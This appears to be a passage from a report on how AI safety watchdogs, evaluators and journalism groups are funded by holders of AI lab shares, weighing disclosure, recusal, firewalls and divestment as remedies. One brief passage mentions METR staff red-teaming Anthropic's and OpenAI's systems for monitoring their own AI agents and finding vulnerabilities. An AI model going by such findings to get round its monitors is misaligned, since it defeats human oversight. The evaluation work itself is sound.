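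Even so, if Anthropic collapsed, Good Ventures would still have about $10 billion, enough for ten years of AI grants at the 2026 rate if it funded nothing else. Bass's claim that the money depends on Anthropic's survival fits Tallinn much better, since nearly all his wealth is in the company.

Moskovitz replied that he gained nothing personally from the shares, but Bass was describing a foundation that gets richer as Anthropic grows. Alexander Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Coefficient is still connected to them, though, because it advises the foundation.

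#### Who pays METR

METR says that it is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its list of supporters includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears. The list is incomplete and gives no amounts, so they could still have donated, but it doesn't support the idea that they are METR's main backers.

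METR's first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, which collects money from many donors for a few ambitious projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

The newest money is harder to trace. METR's *Updates* page reported in August 2026 that the group had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much came from people with lab shares. SFF promised METR at most about $2.2 million in 2026, which would be only 3% of the $71 million even if all of it counted towards that total. Protos doubled the total to get a yearly figure of $142 million, which is misleading because commitments are often meant to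 be spent over several years.

METR's list does show that money from Anthropic's early investors reaches METR by other routes. One is Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and another is SFF, which Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund. So Bass was right that some of METR's supporters gain when Anthropic does, but wrong to say that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, fits his description of financial dependence better. Its *Funders* page lists the date of each donation of $70,000 or more, and shows about $26 million from Coefficient in 2026 alone.

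METR also needs researchers more than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the sums it had raised. Because it can't spend its money fast enough, it has less reason to fear losing one donor.

METR's need for access to the labs gives it a more direct reason to be gentle with them than a foundation's shares do. Labs give METR free use of their models, which it calls significant. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under the agreement METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data. But Protos reported that the agreement ran for only eight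 weeks, so METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to renew it.

#### What METR has found

METR's published work on Anthropic doesn't look like advertising or alarm. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found several. The exercises suggest that METR doesn't go easy on Anthropic, though the results are hard to compare because the systems differ.

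METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator whose job was to spread fear would be unlikely to call the risk low. Bass could reply that METR reassures people about Anthropic while Tarbell frightens them about AI in general. That makes his theory more consistent but much harder to disprove, because a harsh METR report would have fitted it too.

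#### The Tarbell Center

Bass's charge is better supported in the case of Tarbell. Protos found two awards to Tarbell, totalling $3.7 million, in Coefficient's grants archive, and reported that Tarbell acknowledged Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell offers news organisations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more, according to Wilcox, and has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Bass added that The Verge, Science and TIME have also carried its journalists' work. A reader could easily finish one of these articles without knowing that a foundation with Anthropic shares had helped to pay for it.

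Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting. Bass cited no instruction from a donor and no story that a fellow had slanted to benefit Anthropic. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which ran an article on how donations from Anthropic's employees might compromise the groups meant to check the company. That article is some evidence against the claim that Tarbell was built to protect Anthropic.

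Tarbell's funding could still affect which stories it pursues. A donor worried about catastrophe will probably support journalists with the same worry, and they may write more about runaway AI than about working conditions in data centres. But the donor's beliefs would produce this pattern even if the donor owned no shares.

### Whether alarm pays

Bass's theory depends on alarm raising Anthropic's value, though the rise could be small. A foundation with 0.8% of a company worth $965 billion would recover the $3.7 million given to Tarbell if the company's value rose by about $460 million, or 0.05%. A slight increase in customers' respect for Anthropic's models could do that, so the accusation isn't absurd on its face.

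A similarly small chance of a loss counts against the charge. As with a campaign for a general halt, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a limit that halved Anthropic's value would cost the foundation about $3.9 million on average, slightly more than Tarbell received. Alarm therefore pays a shareholder only if it leads to admiration or mild rules, and a donor can't easily control which rules frightened voters will demand.

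The timing is also evidence against the charge that donors fund alarm to make money. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so their shares in it can't be why they started, although the shares may have given them a reason to continue.

Bass and Wilcox both cited Jacob Coxon, who warned when he left Anthropic that AI could kill everyone. Bass treated him as a product of the network. Wilcox noted that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for him the day after he quit, and that it had also worked with people associated with MIRI. Professional publicity makes the resignation look less spontaneous, but the MIRI connection links it to Anthropic's opponents, not its shareholders.

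Coxon also had no financial reason to help Anthropic. AInauten's *Scoop*, which relays an Axios interview, reported that he left two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

### How the two charges fit together

Knowing only that a donor owns part of Anthropic doesn't help predict whether the donor will be soft on labs or pay for alarm, because a critic can use the shares to explain either. The critic can say that the shares bought a quiet donor's silence, or that a loud donor is loud because fear is good for business.

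Both charges could be true of a donor who funds alarm about AI in general but goes easy on one company. The donor might fund attacks on rival labs while sparing the one they partly own, or might back rules that their lab can meet more easily than its competitors can. The next table shows how different patterns of funding would count for or against each charge.

| Pattern of funding | Softness | Paid alarm |
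|---|---|---|
| Few warnings or campaigns about any lab | Supports | Counts against |
| Loud general warnings, nothing aimed at the donor's own lab | Supports | Supports |
| Campaigns mainly against rival labs | Supports | Supports |
| Support for rules the donor's own lab opposes | Counts against | Counts against |

Groups that Tallinn funds have attacked Anthropic as well as its rivals, so the third pattern doesn't describe him well. Their lobbying is a better test of the fourth pattern.

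In 2024 Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made labs responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then gave the amended version cautious support. In 2025 Encode sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. In 2026 Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, largely because it would have overridden state laws. Tallinn's grantees wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did in two of these three cases and agreed with it in the other, which is evidence against the charge that they were working for Anthropic's shareholders.

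Limits on exporting advanced chips to China fit the accusation better. Anthropic has lobbied for them, and Coefficient has funded research on controlling AI chips. The limits hold back Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little, because it already refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Wilcox presents the lobbying as self-interest. But many people with no shares in any lab support the same limits for national security reasons, so supporting them is weak evidence of self-interest.

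Three bills are too few to settle the question, and nobody can trace Tallinn's general support to a particular lobbying campaign. A researcher could extend the test by listing every AI bill on which Anthropic disagreed with safety groups, and checking whether groups funded by its shareholders sided with Anthropic more often than groups funded by others. Evaluators with and without shareholder funding could judge the same risk report without knowing which lab wrote it. If Good Ventures sold its Anthropic shares and its grants stayed the same, both charges would look weaker.

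### What the ties cost honest critics

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most careful version of the complaint, without relying on claims about motives, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He mapped the connections among billionaires, labs, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published conditions for embedded evaluation. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had also been a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy.

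One test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applied this test and asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the evaluators. He argued that moving shares into a charity would not repair the public's trust, because trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as how people behave.

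Bak-Coleman's comparison supports the charge of softness more than it supports Bass's charge. People usually worry that oil or tobacco money will make research understate dangers, not exaggerate them. But he also dismissed the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim. People who distrust the warnings and people who find the evaluators too gentle can therefore cite the same funding ties.

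Critics suffer much of the damage from this charge, even if they own no lab shares. If a Tarbell fellow writes an accurate story about an OpenAI accident, OpenAI's defenders may discuss the fellow's funding instead of the accident. If METR reports that Anthropic's risks are low, some readers will assume that it is protecting a donor's investment, and if it reports that they are high, others will call the report marketing. METR can respond with its methods and data, but most people won't read those, and the funding is much easier to understand.

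Refusing donations from lab shareholders would protect a group's reputation, but few groups could afford to, because most of the field's large funders have ties to the labs. A small watchdog that turned down all of these funders might be more credible but unable to pay its staff.

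## Disclosure, recusal, firewalls and divestment

Few watchdogs can afford to refuse every donor who owns lab shares, so most remedies try to make accepting their money safer. Disclosure lets outsiders see a conflict of interest, recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, a firewall keeps certain money out, and divestment ends the shareholding. AI safety organisations have adopted some such rules, but these mostly apply to staff. None of the four funders compared below has a known rule on lab shares that its donors own.

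### What American law makes visible

A private foundation such as Good Ventures must publish an annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which lists its grants, directors and large contributors. Anyone can therefore check whether a foundation has paid a protest group, though often more than a year after the payment. The return gives less detail about investments, because foundations usually itemise their listed shares but can group private companies under general categories. Protos found that Good Ventures did this.

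The return also includes a schedule where foundations have to describe large noncash gifts they receive, and for private foundations this schedule is public. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave their Anthropic shares directly to Good Ventures in 2025, that year's return should show the gift's date and value. It was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest. But the foundation could describe the shares vaguely, and if the couple gave them to a different nonprofit, Good Ventures' return would not list them.

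Securities law does little to make the early donors' stakes public, because they appear to be below the 5% threshold for naming shareholders. But institutions that manage over $100 million of listed American shares have to publish their holdings every three months, although people who manage only their own money are exempt. If the nonprofit that holds the Moskovitz shares falls under this rule, Anthropic could appear in its filings in 2027.

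Donors can also use other legal forms, most of which reveal less.

| Where the money or shares are | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | grants, directors, large contributors | names of private companies it owns |
| Donor-advised fund | grants by the organisation that runs it | which donor recommended each grant |
| Limited liability company | usually nothing about its giving | grants, investments and refusals |
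| 501(c)(4) group | total income and spending, grants to other groups | who gave the money |
| Shares held directly | owners of more than 5% of a voting class | nearly every early investor in Anthropic |

Suppose an Anthropic employee puts shares into a donor-advised fund and recommends a grant to a group that pickets OpenAI. The organisation that runs the fund reports the grant among thousands of others, without linking it to her. If she gave through a limited liability company, the payment might not appear in any public record unless the recipient published it. Anthropic plans to use a limited liability company for its Public Benefit Fund.

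Full disclosure would let readers see the conflict of interest, but not whether a donor refused to fund a campaign because of the shares. It might also make applicants more nervous by confirming how much the donor has to lose.

#### Public First Action

Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, is organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which lets it lobby freely and do some election work without publishing its donors' names. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the group sent at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. Super PACs have to name their donors, but when money arrives through a 501(c)(4), the public record shows only that group's name.

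Anthropic, the only donor Public First Action had disclosed, gave its $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from others, and the group declined to comment on who they were. Six people, including Anthropic employees Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, gave directly to the super PACs and so appear by name. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard."

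Keeping donors anonymous is common in Washington, but Public First Action's main opponent doesn't rely on it in the same way. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, names all its donors. It also funds a 501(c)(4) that doesn't, though Transformer reported that the nonprofit isn't the super PAC's main tool for influencing elections.

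Transformer argued that Public First Action should be more open about its funding, especially because the group puts accountability and transparency first among its AI policy issues. It didn't draft a detailed rule, but it said secrecy matters less for money spent on polls and educational events than for money that reaches super PACs. A rule based on this distinction would require the group to name the donors behind its election spending, but not its other donors.

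If the hidden donors own Anthropic shares, they are helping to elect the people who will decide how strictly to regulate the company. If none of them do, publishing their names could weaken the accusation that the group works for Anthropic's shareholders. But anonymity can also help campaigners, because a lab employee who wants to fund a campaign against her own employer may do it only if her colleagues can't find out.

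### Recusal and written policies

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of internal rules that cover all staff. Everyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might affect their work. They must include relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year.

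Coefficient's lawyers then recommend what to do about each conflict. For a mild one, the investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. For a serious one, the lawyers may ask for an independent reviewer or have the investigator stand aside.

Suppose an investigator's husband works at Anthropic and owns shares in it, and a group applies for money to sue the company. He has no connection with the group, so she would see no problem if she thought only about her ties to applicants. Coefficient's wording is broad enough to cover the conflict, but she or the lawyers would have to realise that a lab's critic can threaten the value of his shares. The summary gives no such example. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, mentioned a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, but that example fits a grant to a lab better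 than a grant to its opponent.

Coefficient also bans its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, and from trading on confidential information. It doesn't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is on it. The ban prevents staff from buying shares in a lab they are about to affect, but it doesn't make them sell shares they already own, and taken literally it would stop them from doing so.

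The summary lists former employers among the ties to report, but it covers future ones only through a general duty to report other conflicts. Joe Carlsmith went straight from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky joined the company after a few months at a think tank. A grantmaker who hopes to do the same has a reason to avoid offending the lab, even if she owns no shares and has no friends there.

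The published rules don't mention shares owned by the donors Coefficient advises, and this is their biggest gap. Even when a grant's investigator has no ties to any lab, the foundation making the grant probably owns Anthropic shares. Recusal can't solve this, because the foundation would own the same shares whoever investigated the grant.

Coefficient staff who count Karnofsky as a close friend or mentor should declare it wherever it could affect their grants, so *Who Funds the Watchdogs* goes too far in claiming that no mechanism exists to stop his job at Anthropic from influencing Coefficient's grants. But outsiders can't check whether staff do this. In August 2017 the organisation stopped publishing most staff relationships and removed most of its old disclosures. One reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, was that some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily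 on the privacy of staff and grantees.

#### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small AI safety grants, debated these rules in public. *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* set out a first draft under which fund managers would recuse themselves if an applicant was a close relative or current romantic partner, but would only have to disclose a close friendship. A broader policy, also still in draft, barred managers from deciding on grants to organisations in which they had a substantial financial interest or that employed a close relative.

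These rules would stop a manager from funding a lab she partly owned, but not from turning down the lab's critics. The draft came closest to covering critics in its list of optional reasons for disclosure. One was that the applicant's organisation competes with a project in which the manager has an interest. A group that sues a lab isn't its competitor, but it threatens the manager's interest in much the same way. The draft could have covered such groups by adding one more example to the list.

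One commenter thought recusal had little downside, since the other managers could still vote and the recused manager could still share what she knew. The draft's author replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and that the whole fund could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. In the author's experience, a grant was much less likely to go ahead when the person who understood it was recused.

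Recusal could be a serious problem for campaigners. If the only panel member who understands litigation owns lab shares and recuses herself, the rest of the panel may turn down the campaigners' request, the same result her bias would have produced. Recusal works better when someone with similar knowledge and no shares takes her place.

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later used an internal policy that made recusal the default but didn't require public disclosure. The policy also allowed a conflicted manager to assess a grant when the alternative was no assessment or a much worse one.

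The LTFF is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz also fund. Oliver Habryka, who started the platform, also helps allocate the LTFF's money, so his organisation, Lightcone, agreed to waive its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver did not address the other funders' interest in the labs.

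#### SFF and Longview

Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have declared conflicts at the start of a round, stayed out of discussions about the groups concerned and not recommended money for them. Other evaluators could still recommend those groups, which avoids some of the drawback that worried the LTFF. But *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* gives funders the final say and contains no rule about their investments. Three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 also chose to remain anonymous, according to SFF, so outsiders can't check every evaluator's ties.

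Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a further check that the company running SFF's rounds added that year. The company can refuse to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good, and it asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It doesn't have to follow their advice. Four of the nine agreed to be named, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

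The company therefore hasn't filled its panel with people friendly to the lab, though outsiders can't judge the five unnamed members. It chose organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with, so members may be judging rivals for the same money. It also shows the funders each member's answers. An organisation asked about a campaign against Anthropic knows that Tallinn may read its reply, so it may be less frank if it hopes for another grant.

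Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* states that at least two staff members must consider a grant exceptional before Longview recommends it, and that donors receive the best case against the grant as well as the case for it. The two-person requirement would make it harder for one biased person to push through a bad grant, but easier for them to block a good one. A copy of the tax return for Longview's American arm on Siviq, a website with nonprofit records, states that directors and officers must read a conflict-of-interest policy when they join and disclose any conflicts on a form.

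| Funder | Staff who own lab shares | Staff with relatives at labs | Donors who own lab shares | Grants to a lab's critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | report relevant interests, trading limits | report them, and stand aside if serious | no known rule | general wording could apply |
| SFF | evaluators declare conflicts | evaluators declare conflicts | no known rule | no known rule |
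| LTFF, closing (draft rules) | no part in grants to a lab they partly own | no part in grants to the relative's employer | no known rule | optional disclosure in similar cases |
| Longview | directors and officers declare conflicts | directors and officers declare conflicts | no known rule | no known rule |

### Firewalls at the evaluators

METR has tightened its rule on donations from lab employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier lab's employee or at an employee's direction, according to its *Why donate?*.

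The words "at the direction of" prevent an Anthropic engineer from getting round the rule by recommending a grant to METR from her donor-advised fund. But if she gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, she hasn't directed the grant. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview's. The wording also doesn't clearly cover former employees, who may still own many shares.

METR doesn't accept compensation for assessing labs' risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that customers normally pay for. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and said several labs provided it even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. METR promises that, in its reports on companies, it will disclose any conflict it can't remove. It could also publish the market value of the tokens each lab gives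 it, so readers could compare this benefit with the donations it refuses. Paying for the tokens would remove the subsidy, but METR would still need the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

Refusing lab money can make hiring harder. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete for researchers with AI labs, where pay has risen very steeply, and that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, has nearly the opposite rule on payment. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in established industries. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and it won't take other grants or investments from a lab it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in the lab recuse themselves.

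A lab that pays Apollo for a report is like a company that pays the accountants who audit its books. Apollo's fee doesn't depend on what the report concludes, but a lab that dislikes the report can hire someone else next time. METR avoids that pressure by refusing payment from labs, so it depends more on donors.

#### Money from shareholders outside the lab

METR's published rule now bars donations from lab employees, even small ones from junior staff, but it does not cover outside investors. METR can therefore still accept large donations from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from him in SFF's 2025 round, of which $428,000 came with a matching pledge.

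There is a reasonable case for treating the engineer and Tallinn differently. The engineer might work on the model that METR is testing, and her managers could encourage their staff to give, while an outside investor has no such role. But if METR wants to avoid depending on people who would lose money from a harsh report, Tallinn is the greater concern because he has far more to lose.

An evaluator could instead refuse money from anyone who holds more than a set percentage of their wealth in lab shares. A 10% limit would exclude Tallinn and probably Good Ventures, but not a foundation with a very small stake, such as Ford. The field would struggle under a total ban, because Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and SFF expected to supply about three-quarters of the 2026 funding on Manifund's list of AI safety funders, though some of Coefficient's donors may own no lab shares.

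Campaign groups such as CAIS and MIRI seem to have fewer written rules of this kind. Campaigners rarely need a lab's permission to do their work, so they have less access to protect than METR does.

### Selling the shares or giving them away

Barnes went further in her own finances than METR's rule on donations requires, selling all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. A sale ends the seller's direct financial interest, so outsiders don't have to trust her to ignore it, but it doesn't change her friendships or opinions.

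Donors who sell also give up future gains. In 2024 Äripäev estimated Tallinn's whole fortune at €474 million, less than a twentieth of its estimate two years later. If he had sold all his Anthropic shares then, he would have removed the conflict but missed out on billions of euros he could have given to AI safety. He couldn't have known the shares would do so well, and selling early would look wise if they had collapsed.

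Selling may also mean losing influence. After Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, he wrote in an online discussion that his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, wasn't planning to sell all her shares, partly because they carry important voting rights. This argument is stronger for a founder than for Tallinn or Moskovitz, who can't outvote the founders. The lock-up also prevents some early investors from selling for up to a year after the listing.

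#### Transfer to a foundation

Moskovitz gave up his private gain by transferring his shares to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit now has an interest in Anthropic's success. It would owe much less tax on a sale than he would have. An American who sells shares at a large profit may owe federal tax of up to 23.8% of the gain, plus state tax, while a private foundation pays 1.39%. On a gain of $7 billion, the federal bill would be about $1.7 billion for the individual and $97 million for the foundation. Tax is therefore a weak reason for a foundation to keep the shares once it is free to sell them.

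Federal law also regulates what foundations do with their shares, but for other purposes. The self-dealing rules forbid most transactions between a private foundation and its main donors, its managers or their families, even at a fair price. They also forbid these people from using the foundation's assets for their own benefit. If Moskovitz's nonprofit is a private foundation, he generally can't buy the shares back.

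Suppose Ruth, the imaginary donor from earlier sections, keeps some lab shares for herself and makes her foundation refuse to fund a picket of the lab. She may be protecting her own wealth, but she probably hasn't broken the self-dealing rules, because the foundation hasn't sold her anything or spent any money on her.

Congress wrote the rules on excess business holdings to stop families from controlling companies through their foundations. A private foundation and its insiders may together own up to 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if outsiders control the company. A foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. Holdings of 2% or less are generally exempt. Donor-advised funds are subject to similar limits.

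Forbes put the Moskovitz stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, so these rules don't require a sale. A foundation could have nearly all its money in Anthropic and still own well under 2% of the company.

Private foundations also have to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, so a $7 billion stake would add about $350 million to the required payout. But the foundation could raise the cash by selling its other investments first, which would leave it even more dependent on the lab.

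#### Gradual sale and blind trusts

A donor who doesn't want to sell everything at once can set a timetable. A foundation with $7.7 billion in lab shares could sell a twentieth of its original holding every three months, or $385 million worth at a constant price, and finish in five years. If a campaign cut the lab's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million at the start and $38.5 million halfway through. Fixing the timetable in advance also prevents the donor from repeatedly finding reasons to wait.

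A blind trust gives control of the shares to an independent trustee, who doesn't tell the owner what the trust buys or sells. Politicians use such trusts so they can't favour their own investments. But a donor who puts Anthropic shares into one knows what it contains on the first day. The conflict remains until the trustee sells the shares, and the sale can't affect the donor's judgement until she learns of it. A blind trust with instructions to diversify is therefore much better than one that holds the shares.

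None of the main AI safety donors appears to have announced a blind trust or a timetable for selling lab shares.

### Changing who controls the money

Donors can also keep their shares but let someone else decide where to give their money, an arrangement called independent regranting. Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which is already operating, comes closest to this. Evaluators rank the applications, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if Tallinn brings $10 million to a round, another donor brings $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 campaign, Tallinn pays $200,000 and the other donor pays $100,000.

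According to the announcement *Lightcone Commons*, nobody can veto an evaluator's recommendations, but funders keep full control over their money. An evaluator can therefore recommend a picket of Anthropic, and Tallinn can decline to pay for it. His refusal needn't end the campaign, because another donor could pay the whole cost. Evaluators receive 2% of what they recommend, which may give them a reason to stay popular with the funders who decide whom to follow.

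*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* is by a regrantor who is recommending grants through the platform with a private donor's money. This kind of regranting brings in evaluators whom a large foundation might never hire. A stronger version would require the donor to give up the power to refuse the recommended grants. She could transfer the money permanently to a charity whose managers own no lab shares and make the final decisions, but she would still have chosen the managers.

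#### Several funders for each watchdog

Coefficient has proposed that more funders enter AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares the field with drug research, where it says safeguards include required disclosures, independent review boards and competing sources of funding. METR already has varied supporters, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which has no obvious reason to protect a lab's share price.

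A watchdog with four equal funders loses a quarter of its income if one of them leaves in anger. Having several funders protects it much less if they all own Anthropic shares than if they made their money in different ways.

#### Endowments and a fund for critics

Two natural responses to the problem are to give AI watchdogs unconditional endowments early on and to create a fund reserved for labs' critics, but no one seems to have published a detailed plan for either.

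An endowment lets a watchdog live on investment returns, so it doesn't have to please anyone to survive. Redwood Research spent $2.9 million in 2024. To sustain that by drawing 4% a year, it would need an endowment of about $73 million, roughly twice the $36 million it later received from Coefficient. If the donor gave the endowment in lab shares, the watchdog would have to sell them promptly or take on the donor's conflict of interest. Donors may object that a group can become lazy or change its aims once nobody can stop its funding, and that money locked in an endowment can't be spent on urgent work.

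Donors who own lab shares might promise a fixed 5% of their AI giving to a fund for the labs' critics, run by managers who own no lab shares. The donors would have no veto over grants and wouldn't learn which groups had applied. If Good Ventures gave 5% of its expected $1 billion in AI grants for 2026, the fund would receive $50 million. SFF recommended only about $3 million for protest and legal groups that year.

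A donor who sincerely believes that campaigns against labs do more harm than good has a strong reason not to pay for them. The fund might also encourage groups to exaggerate their hostility to labs to qualify for grants. Its managers could reduce that risk by judging campaigns on their evidence and likely effects, and by refusing to exempt the donors' own labs.

None of these changes would guarantee access to unreleased models, because the labs control it. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR has acknowledged that labs have no legal duty to give outsiders the access that safety tests require. A group with secure funding could more easily cope with losing access, but only a law or a binding contract could prevent a lab from withdrawing it.

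The table shows how well each remedy would address the four ways lab shares could affect campaigners, if donors or groups applied it fully. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these remedies among AI safety donors.

| Remedy | Status | Refused grants | Choice of staff | Self-censorship | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of lab shares | partial, by law or choice | exposes the conflict | exposes the conflict | may help or worsen it | no effect |
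| Recusal of conflicted staff | adopted by some funders | some help, none if the conflict is the donor's | little | little | no effect |
| Ban on money from labs and their staff | adopted by METR | no effect | no effect on funders | helps with labs, less with outside shareholders | little, if free access continues |
| Transfer to a foundation | adopted by Moskovitz | removes private gain only | little | little | no effect |
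| Sale of the shares | adopted by Barnes, not known among the main donors | removes the financial motive | slow effect, since advisers stay | strong, if applicants know | no effect |
| Blind trust | no known adopter among the main donors | strong only after the trustee sells | little | some help after a sale | no effect |
| Regranting with a donor veto | adopted by Lightcone Commons | some help, if others can pay | brings in more evaluators | some help | no effect |
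| Several independent funders | adopted by METR, proposed for the field | strong, if their wealth has different sources | some help | strong | no effect |
| Early endowment | no known proposer | strong for groups that receive one | little | strong | makes the loss easier to bear |
| Fund reserved for critics | no known proposer | strong | strong, if its managers are independent | strong | no effect |
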